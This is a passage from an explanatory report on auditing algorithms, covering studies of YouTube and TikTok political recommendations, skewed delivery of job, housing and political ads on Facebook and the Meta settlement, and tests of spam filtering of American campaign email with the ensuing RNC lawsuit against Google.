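The baseline is the regression's estimate for a hypothetical user with no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos in the first 60, not an average over real people. The last column is more useful. Other things being equal, someone with 40 far-right videos among the first 60 would have an "up next" gap about 0.12, or one and a half standard deviations, larger than someone with none. For centrist users, the bots and the person differed little. The gap did not change noticeably as the bots went further along the trail. A smaller test on far-left viewers gave similar results.

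Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested whether YouTube recommends a sudden run of far-right videos after someone watches several in a row. Their earlier browsing study had found that such bursts of viewing predict more partisan viewing later. After a burst, the gap between the person and the bots generally widened, so the later viewing came from the person's own choices rather than from such a run of recommendations.

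In a second experiment, with 44 far-right histories, bots switched to a centrist person's videos. The sidebar stopped reflecting the old history after about 30 videos. The home page also became neutral on average by then, but still offered a few far-right videos after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the home page's adjustment but did not affect the sidebar.

This is the best design of the group. It shows that heavy partisans would have seen more moderate videos if they had let YouTube choose, but not what they would have watched if YouTube had no recommender. A person can pick the most extreme of 20 suggestions every time, while a bot that takes the first one or chooses at random will usually miss it. The calculation then attributes that video to the person's preference, even though the recommender supplied it. It also attributes to the person any tastes that earlier recommendations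 helped to form, because the experiment takes the person's history as given. Finally, the scores seem to cover channels of every kind, so some of the moderation may come from music or cooking videos replacing political ones.

### Subscribers and outside links

Chen and colleagues recorded both what YouTube recommended to real people and what they chose. From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension save the pages they visited, including the recommendations beside each YouTube video. The researchers had lists of 322 "alternative" channels, such as those of Joe Rogan and Steven Crowder, and 290 "extremist" ones, such as that of the white supremacist David Duke.

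A small group did most of the watching. Its members scored high on measures of racial resentment and hostility to women, which most of the sample had completed in a 2018 survey, two years before the recording. They often subscribed to the channels or reached them through links on other sites. Only 3% of participants who did not already subscribe to such a channel watched one of its videos because of a recommendation.

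Three per cent is a small share of a sample, but on a platform as large as YouTube it would be a lot of people. Chen and colleagues treat it as a lower bound. Subscribing also leads to recommendations, so YouTube kept recommending these videos to people who had once subscribed. The extension could not show how they had first found the channels.

### Time, method or definition

Timing could explain part of the disagreement. The commenters whom Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed moved before 2019, while Haroon, Chen and the counterfactual bot study all tested YouTube after its change. But the browsing histories from 2016 to 2019 showed no sign of a systematic effect either, which makes it harder to believe that the recommender strongly radicalised viewers until YouTube fixed it. Outsiders cannot rebuild the old system to test it. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the people most susceptible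 to extreme videos may have found them before 2019. They would appear in later data as committed subscribers, and any earlier influence of the recommender on them would be missed.

Differences in definitions also explain much of the disagreement between studies. Joe Rogan's channel accounted for 21.8% of the time that Chen's participants spent on "alternative" channels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues put him in their mildest group, but Haroon and colleagues classed that whole group as "problematic", along with a category called "socialist". A viewer who moves from cable news to Rogan has therefore moved towards problematic content under Haroon's definition, even though Horta Ribeiro's classification places Rogan outside the Alt-right.

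"Radicalisation" is used just as loosely. The survey by Pappalardo and colleagues defines it as items or individual attributes moving towards an extreme, so the term can apply to a playlist or a person. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues adopted a definition based on growing commitment to conflict between groups, but could measure only comments. A systematic review of 23 YouTube studies published between 2013 and 2021 did not pool their results because the designs and outcome measures varied too much.

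The studies after 2019 are more compatible than their titles suggest. YouTube gave partisan accounts mostly videos that matched their politics. It rarely recommended extreme channels, and did so mainly to people who already watched similar things. None of these studies found the steady, large escalation described in the original accusation. They don't settle whether it happened before 2019, and the evidence for that period is weaker on both sides.

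### TikTok during the 2024 American election

TikTok recommends almost everything in its "For You" feed, so subscriptions and outside links matter less than on YouTube. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, tested the feed over 27 weeks before the election. Each week they set up new accounts on 21 phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. A few accounts in Georgia did not watch the political videos first. The 323 successful runs produced about 284,000 recommendations. The researchers used votes from three language models to classify the politics of the videos that had English transcripts, about a quarter of the total.

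Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material favourable to their side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Most of the second difference came from videos attacking the account's own party, which Democratic accounts received at a rate of 14.2% and Republican accounts at 5.8%. Videos praising the other party were almost equally rare for both.

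The feeds of both groups became more partisan as the election approached. Each account lasted only a week, so this trend cannot have come from individual accounts getting more partisan recommendations the longer they were used. Within each week, the share of political videos jumped after the training and then declined, though it stayed well above that of the untrained accounts.

The cause of the skew is unclear. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models in which recommendations depended only on public data such as likes, comments and follower counts, and these predicted a much smaller skew than the real one. TikTok also uses signals it does not publish. The choice of channels used to train the accounts may be partly responsible. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican set leaned towards independent creators. If TikTok groups users by the kind of creator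 they watch, this difference may also have affected its recommendations.

*How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025) reports on about 200 accounts that logged in twice a day for half an hour, from late July to late November 2024. Between them, the accounts received 518 posts by the Harris and Trump campaigns. TikTok showed campaign posts even to accounts that followed nobody, apparently because the posts were popular, but it showed more of them to accounts that followed more news channels.

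### Viewers who never refuse

A bot that follows recommendations accepts every one, whereas real viewers also skip videos, search for others, subscribe and leave, and the platform adjusts its recommendations in response. Tests with these bots therefore show what would happen to a viewer who never refused a recommendation, and nobody knows how many people come close to that. Giving a bot a real person's viewing history makes the test more realistic, but only until the bot starts choosing videos by its programmed rule.

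Bots also behave differently from real users. The counterfactual bots, for example, compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. On TikTok, Ibrahim and colleagues started 567 runs, of which 323 worked, and had to stop when the company stepped up its detection of bots after 11 November 2024. Their accounts were all new, with stated ages of 22 to 24, so the results may not hold for a 50-year-old who has used the app for years.

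The main limitation of automated accounts is that they have no opinions to change. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that their feeds had moved towards their own side. The sample was not representative, and respondents reported what they noticed in their feeds, not whether it persuaded them. To measure persuasion, researchers have to show recommendations to real viewers, as in the YouTube experiments of *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

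## Test advertisements and who is shown them

Advertising is easier to test than recommendations on YouTube or TikTok because anyone can pay to place an advertisement, while researchers have to wait and see what those platforms recommend. A researcher writes an advertisement, chooses an audience and sets a budget. The platform then shows the advertisement and reports how many people saw it, broken down by sex, age and location.

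To measure delivery skew, the researcher keeps the targeting neutral, for example by choosing all adults in the United States. If a single advertisement is shown mostly to men, the reason may be that more men were online that day. The better audits therefore run two advertisements at the same time, with the same targeting and budget. Both compete with the same rival advertisements for the same users, so a difference in who sees them must come from the advertisements themselves.

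### How a small difference becomes a large one

Suppose an employer offers $10 for each click on a job advertisement. The system predicts that 1.0% of men and 0.8% of women who see it will click, so showing it to a man is worth 10 cents and showing it to a woman is worth 8 cents. Another advertiser offers 9 cents to reach any man or woman. The employer therefore wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. Because of a 20% difference in predicted click rates, only men see the job advertisement, although neither the employer nor the platform wanted this.

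The same thing can happen when the predictions are equal. If the job advertisement is worth 9 cents for everybody, but rivals offer 8 cents for men and 10 cents for women, only men will see it.

Rivals' offers vary in practice, so the skew is usually less extreme. Suppose the best rival offer is equally likely to be any amount between 4 and 12 cents. An offer of 10 cents to show the advertisement to a man then wins 75% of auctions, and an offer of 8 cents to show it to a woman wins 50%. If equal numbers of men and women are online, 60% of the showings go to men.

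One-sided feedback can preserve the skew. In the first example, the system never shows the advertisement to a woman, so it collects no data to test whether its prediction of 0.8% was too low.

### Arrest records and high-paying jobs

The early audits examined advertisements that other people had bought. In 2012 Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard researcher, found that a search for her name brought up an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records. She paid for its report on her, which listed no arrest.

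Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, tested whether this happened more often to people with names like hers. She collected the full names of 2,184 real people with first names given mainly to Black babies (such as DeShawn) or mainly to white babies (such as Jill). She searched for each name on Google and on the Reuters website, which carried advertisements supplied by Google.

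On Reuters, the word "arrest" appeared in 60% of Instant Checkmate's advertisements for the Black-identifying names and 48% of those for the white-identifying names. On Google, 92% of the company's advertisements for the Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 80% for the white-identifying names, although the latter figure is based on only 66 advertisements. The advertisements appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

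Sweeney put the probability of the Reuters result arising by chance below 0.1%. That figure is probably too low, because she treated every advertisement as independent even though the 2,184 people shared just 63 first names. There were also exceptions, such as Dustin, a name given mostly to white people, which got "arrest" advertisements 81% of the time on Reuters.

Sweeney could not establish the cause. Instant Checkmate might have supplied harsher wording for Black-identifying names, but its founders told her that they had given Google the same texts for groups of last names. Google let advertisers submit several versions of a text and learned which got the most clicks. If people clicked on "arrested?" more often after searching for a Black-identifying name, the system could have learned their prejudice without anyone programming it to. But few people search for any one full name, so the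 system would probably have had to combine clicks from searches for different people with the same first name, and Sweeney could not see whether it did.

For *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) built AdFisher, a program that runs simulated web users with different profiles and compares the advertisements they receive. When the gender in Google's advertising settings was female, the simulated users were shown an advertisement related to high-paying jobs less often than when it was male. The researchers could not tell whether Google, the advertiser, the websites or other users were responsible. For example, the advertiser might have chosen to target men, a possibility that researchers can rule out by buying the advertisement themselves.

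### A careers advertisement in 191 countries

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, tested who was shown an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran it on Facebook in 191 countries with settings meant to be neutral between men and women. It reached 20% more men than women, according to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute, a Canadian university institute, and the gap was wider among younger people.

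A lack of interest among women does not explain this. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports that in the United States, more women than men were in Facebook's targeting category for people interested in science or engineering. The women who saw the advertisement also clicked on it more often than the men did. Lambrecht and Tucker examined whether the system had learned from sexist behaviour in some countries by comparing delivery with World Bank data on women's education, employment and general inequality in each country.

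*Algorithmic Bias?* concludes that the cause is price. Younger women are a prized audience, so other advertisers bid more to reach them. A system that looks for the cheapest showings therefore delivers a neutral advertisement mostly to men, as in the example with equal predictions above.

A click cost about 12 cents for either sex, and clicks by women cost only a tiny fraction of a cent more. The auction example shows how such a small gap could still matter. Prices paid may also understate the gap, because an advertiser pays only in the auctions it wins, so they exclude the expensive showings to women that it lost.

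### Budgets and pictures

If price drives the skew, a larger budget should reduce it. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested this by running the same Facebook advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest. Because only the budget changed, this supports Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation.

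Ali and colleagues then kept the budget fixed and changed the content. A bodybuilding advertisement reached an audience more than 75% male, and a cosmetics advertisement reached one more than 90% female. Adding the headline and text to a blank advertisement made little difference, but adding the picture produced almost all of the skew. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the skew reversed within an hour.

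Users' reactions could not easily explain this reversal, because men and women did not noticeably change how often they clicked. The skew was also present from the start, before many people had seen either advertisement. The researchers suspected that Facebook's software was automatically classifying the pictures and predicting who would be interested.

To check whether software was responding to the pictures, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but the file still contained the image data. When the ads targeted all American users, the audience was about 58% male for the masculine pictures and about 44% male for the feminine ones. The invisible pictures produced much the same split as the visible ones. Since no viewer could tell the invisible pictures apart, software must have been distinguishing them.

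### Jobs and homes

Everyone involved probably wants a cosmetics advertisement to reach mostly women, but American law prohibits discrimination in advertising jobs and housing. Ali and colleagues therefore ran advertisements for 11 kinds of job, with five different pictures for each kind and links to real vacancies.

Facebook does not report the race of people who see an advertisement, so the researchers inferred it from location, which Facebook does report. North Carolina publishes its voters' names, addresses and race. From these records, they uploaded a list containing only white voters from some parts of the state and only Black voters from other parts. About 10% of showings fell outside these areas, and the researchers had to leave those out of the racial breakdown.

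The audiences differed sharply:

- **Lumber industry jobs** went to an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white.
- **Janitor jobs** went to an audience that was over 65% female and over 75% Black.
- **Supermarket cashier jobs** went to an audience that was 85% female in the most skewed case.
- **Taxi driver jobs** went to an audience that was 75% Black in the most skewed case.

All the job advertisements ran at the same time, with the same target audience and budget. Other advertisers' bids could raise the price of reaching women, but they would raise it equally for the lumber job and the cashier job. Competition therefore cannot explain why the people shown the two advertisements differed, although the budget test shows that competition can skew both audiences in the same direction.

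For housing, Ali and colleagues varied whether a property was for sale or rent and how expensive it seemed. They ran each advertisement twice, swapping which areas supplied the white and Black voters, in case people in one city preferred cheap houses. The share of Black users in the audience ranged from 51% to over 72%. These results come from a few dozen advertisements that the researchers bought themselves, and they say the results cannot show how job or housing advertisements are delivered in general.

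### Skew and qualifications

Some skew in job advertisements might be defensible. If more men than women have a licence to drive lorries, an advertisement for lorry drivers may reach more men because more of them qualify. Comparing advertisements for lumberjacks and cashiers cannot rule this out.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, compared advertisements for similar jobs at companies whose workforces differ in gender. For example, Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and Instacart's are more often women. If qualifications determined who saw the advertisements, both should reach the same mix of men and women. On Facebook, the audiences were instead skewed in the same direction as the companies' workforces. The researchers did not find this skew on LinkedIn, so a large platform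 can apparently deliver job advertisements without it.

The comparison does not rule out that women are more interested in working for Instacart and more likely to click on its ads. But even then, Facebook was using past users' choices to decide which jobs other women would hear about.

### The price of reaching the other side

Most of the team behind the 2019 Facebook study tested political advertisements in *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), which appeared at a conference in 2021. They found that the price Facebook in effect charged to reach a user depended on whether the user's inferred politics matched the advertisement.

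This follows from the same auction. If conservatives are half as likely as liberals to click on a Democratic candidate's advertisement, the campaign has to bid twice as much per click to make an equally strong offer for them. With a fixed budget, it will mostly reach people who already agree with it. A campaign might not have noticed this because of how Facebook reported results. Some platforms had restricted targeting in response to worries about political advertising. The study concluded that this would not be enough to get political messages to users with diverse views, because the platform narrows the audience after the campaign has chosen it.

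### The Meta settlement

Regulators also concentrated on targeting at first. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers on Facebook could exclude people with particular "ethnic affinities" from seeing housing advertisements. In 2019 Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from using age, gender or ZIP code to target advertisements for housing, jobs or credit. But the audiences for Ali and colleagues' advertisements were skewed even though the researchers had not used discriminatory targeting.

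A 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice was the first to require a change to ad delivery itself. It covered housing advertisements, and Meta chose to extend the change to advertisements for jobs and credit. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is the best independent account of the result.

Meta built a Variance Reduction System, or VRS, which works as follows:

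1. It finds the *eligible ratio*, which is each group's share of all the advertisements shown in the past 30 days to people who fit the advertiser's targeting. Users state their own gender, and Meta estimates race from surname and ZIP code.
2. Once the advertisement is running, the system repeatedly measures the *delivery ratio*, which is each group's share of the times this advertisement has been shown.
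3. If the two ratios differ, it raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to bring them closer together.

The settlement measures the remaining difference by

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

If men and women should each get 50% of the showings but men get 40% and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. In other words, a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men. (This is not what statisticians mean by variance.)

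Meta had to meet each limit for only some housing advertisements. The table shows the required percentage for each limit.

| Times shown | Gender, 5% limit | Gender, 10% limit | Estimated race, 5% limit | Estimated race, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 | 78.3% | 90.2% | 56.8% | 80.1% |
| At least 1,000 | 84.5% | 91.7% | 61.0% | 81.0% |

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department could reject it. Every four months, Meta gave Guidehouse totals for each housing advertisement, and Guidehouse recalculated the variances and compared them with the targets. It ran no test advertisements, could not look inside Meta's systems, and received no information on cost. Guidehouse could therefore confirm that Meta's figures met the targets, but it could do little to confirm that the figures were accurate.

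### What the targets leave out

Imana and colleagues found several ways to satisfy the settlement without helping anyone. For example, its targets are based on the number of showings rather than the number of people, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as balanced.

The terms also count every advertisement above the minimum equally, whether Meta showed it a thousand times or a million. Meta could in principle leave alone the 19% of advertisements it shows most often and still meet the 81% target for race. The researchers estimated the effect using about 33,000 American political advertisements from 2024, because Meta publishes data on those. The most-shown 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. The study offers no evidence that Meta used this loophole.

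Another problem is *levelling down*, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off. In the earlier example with varying rivals, the employer's offer was worth 10 cents for men, which won 75% of auctions, and 8 cents for women, which won 50%. Multiplying the bid for women by 1.25 would raise their rate to 75%, while multiplying the bid for men by 0.8 would lower theirs to 50%. Both changes remove the variance, but the second does so by showing the job to fewer men, without showing it to any more women.

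### An outside test of the remedy

Imana and colleagues measured what VRS does in practice by running pairs of identical advertisements and declaring one of each pair as housing to switch the system on. Meta may reject real housing advertisements that are not declared as such, so the researchers instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. They repeated each test on three groups of North Carolina voters, for a total of 36 pairs, half for race and half for gender.

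VRS clearly reduced racial skew. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS, but with it the variance fell below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS, so there was less room for improvement.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the results of all the advertisements with VRS on. This is partly circular, because advertisements tend to be close to their own average. A golf advertisement and a hair advertisement reached similar mixes of people once VRS was on, which is still informative, but the test would miss an error that shifted every advertisement's results in the same direction.

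VRS also reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12%. In four of the six tests with the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement, which is consistent with levelling down.

VRS also seemed weaker where the law did not require it. Without VRS, 60–65% of the people who saw the hair advertisement were Black. The share fell to 43–44% when the researchers declared the advertisement as housing, but only to 55–60% when they declared it as a job or credit advertisement. That comparison used one advertisement and three repetitions, so it is more a reason to ask Meta for its figures on jobs and credit than a measurement of how VRS performs there.

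Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler remedy, dividing the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in each group than a single $20 campaign with VRS. So the loss of reach comes from how Meta built the system and is not an unavoidable effect of fairness.

An employer usually cannot do this, however. Lambrecht and Tucker point out in *Algorithm-Based Advertising* that many countries forbid targeting a job advertisement at one sex, so laws against discrimination rule out a simple way to correct the skew. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget for the advertiser, using the estimates of race it already uses for VRS.

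Meta planned to extend VRS to advertisements for insurance and other financial products from January 2025. The settlement and VRS concern the United States, but in 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements. The evidence included tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which had paid to advertise real vacancies on Facebook, taken from the job site Indeed. Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026) quotes Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, who says that these advertisements used gender-neutral pictures and wording. The skew in who saw them therefore did not depend on an employer choosing a picture of a man or a woman.

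### Why advertisers' own tests go wrong

Delivery skew also harms advertisers who want to know which of their advertisements works better. They usually run an A/B test, but the platform does not show each version to everyone in the group assigned to it. It still holds auctions as usual, and if it predicts that the versions appeal to different kinds of people, it will show them to different kinds of people, an effect called *divergent delivery*.

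Suppose two versions of a shoe advertisement work equally well, each getting clicks from 1% of the men and 2% of the women who see it. Because of its picture, version A goes to an audience that is 70% male, while version B's audience is 30% male.

- Version A: 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% = 1.3%.
- Version B: 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 2% = 1.7%.

Version B seems about 30% better, although any particular person would have responded to both versions in the same way. The advertiser has measured the combined effect of the advertisement and the system that chose its audience. That may be enough for a shoe company that will keep using the same platform and settings. But a company that wants to use the winning version on a billboard, or a psychologist who wants to know which message people find more persuasive, would be seriously wrong to attribute the difference to the advertisement itself.

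Larger samples do not help, because the two audiences still differ. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains that an advertisement's audience depends on both the advertiser's targeting and Meta's predictions, and that each campaign setting can influence who sees it. Researchers can therefore choose settings that reduce the role of the predictions. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), which used advertisements to study how the comments under a post affect readers, followed this advice by having the platform maximise the number of people reached instead of engagement.

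This probably reduces the problem without removing it. Ali and colleagues also asked Facebook to maximise reach in their test with invisible pictures, and the audiences still differed by 14 percentage points. Experimenters can compare the age and sex of the people who saw each version, but audiences that match on those may still differ in interests, income or anything else that the platform uses to make predictions but does not report.

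## Test mailboxes and disputes over spam filters

A mail filter is easier to test than an advertising system. A researcher opens some mailboxes, signs them up to mailing lists and counts how many messages go to the spam folder, but few people have done this. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, believed theirs was the first study of how filters treat political campaigns. Many of the later tests come from people with a stake in the result. The best evidence on mail filters comes from about a hundred mailboxes, whereas research on feeds includes randomised experiments and records of more than 200 million users.

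Nearly all of the evidence from test mailboxes concerns American political email. Missing a job offer probably matters more to the recipient than missing a request for a $20 donation, but researchers can't sign a test mailbox up to receive job offers.

### How a filter decides

Email's designers included no way to check who had sent a message, according to the short history of spam in *Agentic AI* (2026). The first organised defence was the *blocklist*, a shared database of internet addresses known to send spam. Some covered whole ranges of addresses, cutting off entire regions or providers along with the spammers. Large mail providers later trained filters on their own users' mail, but a blocklist can still affect whether a message is treated as spam.

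Email providers keep the details of their spam filters secret. Iqbal and colleagues list factors that earlier research found to matter, including a message's wording and format, its sender, and how the recipient reacted to earlier mail.

A simple learned filter can combine such clues by multiplying odds. Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, so the odds that a new message is spam start at 1 to 1. The message contains the phrase "final notice", which is four times as common in spam as in wanted mail, so the odds rise to 4 to 1. Users have often reported the sender, and such a record is five times as common in spam, so the odds rise to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If the provider's threshold is 90%, the message goes to the spam folder. If the sender instead had a good record, of a kind five times as common in wanted mail, the odds would be 4 to 5, a probability of about 44%, and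 the same message would reach the inbox.

A sender's reputation may depend partly on what other senders do. Google's *Email sender guidelines* warn that when several senders share an internet address, each sender's activity affects the reputation of them all.

Any spam filter lets some spam into the inbox and hides some wanted mail. Lowering the threshold for marking mail as spam reduces the first error but increases the second. The second error is also much harder to correct because of one-sided feedback.

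Suppose a filter lets through 1,000 spam messages and hides 1,000 wanted ones. If recipients report one in ten of the spam messages but find and rescue only one in a hundred of the wanted ones, the provider receives 100 corrections of the first kind and ten of the second. An engineer who judged the filter by these corrections would think it let through ten times as many spam messages as it hid wanted ones. She might then lower the threshold for marking mail as spam, which would hide more wanted mail.

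### Three complaints in a thousand

Google tells senders to keep their spam rate below 0.10% and to avoid ever reaching 0.30%, as quoted in Egressif's *Sender Requirements*. Twilio's *Complete guide to sending email to Google* defines the rate as the number of spam reports by users divided by the number of messages that reached the inbox. A high rate leads Gmail to classify more of the sender's mail as spam. Gmail calculates the rate daily, according to the messaging company Bird. Bulk senders above 0.3% are ineligible for Google's help with delivery problems until they stay below that level for seven consecutive days.

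If two campaigns each reach 100,000 inboxes, and 200 people report the first as spam while 400 report the second, their spam rates are 0.2% and 0.4%. Both miss Google's target, but the additional 200 reports put the second campaign over the upper limit, although 99.6% of its recipients never complained.

Such a low limit is defensible because most people who dislike a message just delete it, so 400 reports may represent thousands of annoyed recipients. But the limit is harsh on small mailings, since three reports are enough to hit it if only 1,000 messages reach inboxes.

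The rate also leaves out mail that Gmail has already sent to spam. Suppose Gmail starts sending the second campaign's messages to spam for everyone except its 20,000 keenest supporters, and 20 of them complain. The campaign's rate falls to 0.1%, although 80% of its mail now goes to spam. A low rate can therefore result from filtering, so it does not prove that recipients wanted the mail.

### One mailbox, 171 senders

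In early 2018 several advocacy groups noticed that their Gmail subscribers were opening fewer messages. The news organisation The Markup (2020) obtained data from three of them and from the petition site Change.org. Between January and May 2018, open rates at Gmail fell by at least 47% relative to those of other subscribers. The groups suspected Gmail's "promotions" tab, which holds mail that Gmail considers marketing. The tab is separate from both the spam folder and the "primary" inbox that users see first.

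To find out how Gmail sorted political mail, The Markup opened a new account in October 2019 and signed up for emails from 231 candidates, members of Congress and advocacy groups. Over four months, 171 of them sent 5,134 emails. The journalists did not open or move any of the messages.

| Sender | Primary | Promotions | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential candidates | 6.4% | 63.8% | 29.8% |
| House members' campaigns | 0.7% | 49.5% | 49.8% |
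| House members' official offices | 44.8% | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Advocacy groups and think tanks | 8.9% | 46.4% | 44.8% |
| All | 10.6% | 49.7% | 39.7% |

The two rows for the House of Representatives are the most informative, because The Markup signed up to both the official and campaign lists of the same politicians. Politicians cannot legally send campaign mail from their official addresses. A filter that sorted mail only by politician would have treated both kinds alike, so the content or the method of sending probably matters a great deal.

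Gmail also filtered emails from candidates of the same party very differently. It put 2% of Bernie Sanders's emails in spam and 80% of Beto O'Rourke's. It sent 63% of Pete Buttigieg's to the primary inbox but none of Elizabeth Warren's 66 emails. Calculated from The Markup's figures, the share sent to spam was about 22% for all the Democratic presidential candidates together and 80% for the two Republicans, Joe Walsh and Bill Weld. But both were running for the nomination against Donald Trump, whose own mailing list sent no emails, and two candidates are too few to represent a party.

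The Markup could not determine why Gmail sorted the mail as it did. Google replied that its categories adjust to users' preferences and actions. In a second test in 2020, The Markup found that social justice and political emails often went to promotions. Google said in a statement published with the results that machine learning also classified mail, but "to a lesser extent" than user input. If so, a test with an untouched mailbox leaves out much of what determines where a real person's mail goes.

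### A hundred mailboxes before the 2020 election

Iqbal and colleagues, computer scientists at North Carolina State University, opened 102 accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They subscribed every account to emails from the two main presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. The accounts received 318,108 emails between July and November 2020.

The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched. In those accounts, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails as spam and 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook marked more of the Democratic emails, 95.8% compared with 75.4% of Republican ones. Yahoo also marked more Democratic emails, by 14.2 percentage points. The account holder's stated age and sex, and the ethnicity suggested by the name, made no difference.

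The results were consistent across accounts on the same service, but all the accounts had subscribed to the same campaigns, so this consistency is weaker confirmation than it seems. The percentages are of emails, not candidates, so a few campaigns that send many emails could account for much of the gap. For example, Gmail marked almost all of the Republican emails about Senator Lindsey Graham and South Carolina as spam.

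The researchers checked whether Republican emails simply looked more like spam. They paired emails from the two parties with similar features, such as length, capital letters and number of links, and separately paired emails on similar topics. Gmail's gap narrowed for some topics but stayed above 40 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the sender's politics appeared to play a role.

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. It paired emails by content, but not by how the campaigns had built their mailing lists or how often other people had reported their emails as spam. Iqbal and colleagues thought filters were unlikely to penalise the large marketing firms that sent the emails, but a filter can also track the reputation of a campaign's own web domain.

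The researchers used the remaining accounts to test whether users could change the filters. The table shows what happened on Gmail after they moved mail several times, five days apart.

| What the researchers did | Democratic mail in spam | Republican mail in spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Moved all inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Moved all spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

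Gmail responded strongly to corrections, so a Republican voter who kept moving campaign emails out of the spam folder would soon have received nearly all of them in the inbox. Outlook hardly responded to the same corrections. Reading the emails had a negligible effect on all three services. Iqbal and colleagues pointed out that people rarely open their spam folders, so most undecided voters would never make the corrections that worked on Gmail.

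They also wrote that they had "no reason to believe that there were deliberate attempts" to influence voters. They suggested, as one possibility, that the filters had learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam and had then hidden similar emails from everyone else.

### The Republican lawsuit

In April 2022 the Republican Party's three national committees cited the study in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, *Illegal In-Kind Contributions Made by Google to Biden For President* (Republican National Committee, 2022). They argued that Gmail's filtering amounted to an illegal gift to Democratic campaigns. The commission dismissed the complaint in 2023, according to Rocky Mountain Voice (2025).

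Colvin and Liedtke (2022) reported in *Is Google sending Republican fundraising emails to your spam folder?* that the Republican National Committee (RNC) also sued Google in October 2022. The RNC alleged that Gmail had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. Google denied suppressing the emails.

Sending volume may be an innocent explanation for a monthly pattern in spam filtering. In the 2020 data, Gmail marked a larger share of each party's mail as spam in weeks when that party sent more, and campaigns tend to send the most email just before fundraising deadlines. The RNC could test this explanation by spreading its mail evenly over a month to see whether the days with high spam rates disappear.

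But the RNC said the diversions stopped once it sued, even though it sent more mail before the November election. It also said it had written to people who had recently engaged with its emails, and that its spam rate was within Google's limits, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026). The timing counts against the explanation that the volume of mail caused the diversions. The spam rate is weaker evidence, because it omits mail already in the spam folder and because keen supporters rarely complain.

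In 2023 a federal judge called the lawsuit a "close case" but dismissed it because the RNC had not adequately alleged bad faith. He also held that Section 230, a law that shields online services, protected the filtering. He rejected the Section 230 defence when the RNC tried again, but in 2024 he dismissed the case for good because the claims failed under California law.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld this decision on 16 January 2026 in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). The judges noted that the RNC was not a Gmail user and that Google provides filtering as a service to its users. A legal duty to senders might also discourage useful spam filtering. The court would not order Google to change anything, because the RNC said the problem had stopped in 2022.

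The courts considered only whether the RNC would be entitled to a remedy if its allegations were true. They did not examine whether Gmail was biased, so the TechRadar headline *Gmail does not discriminate against Republicans, judge rules* overstates the 2023 ruling.

### A swapped link and a blocklist

The dispute resumed in the summer of 2025. Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, said that Gmail was flagging emails with links to WinRed, the party's fundraising platform. The firm sent pairs of emails that differed only in the link. According to Townhall, a conservative news site, the emails with WinRed links went to spam with a warning, while those with links to ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent, reached the inbox.

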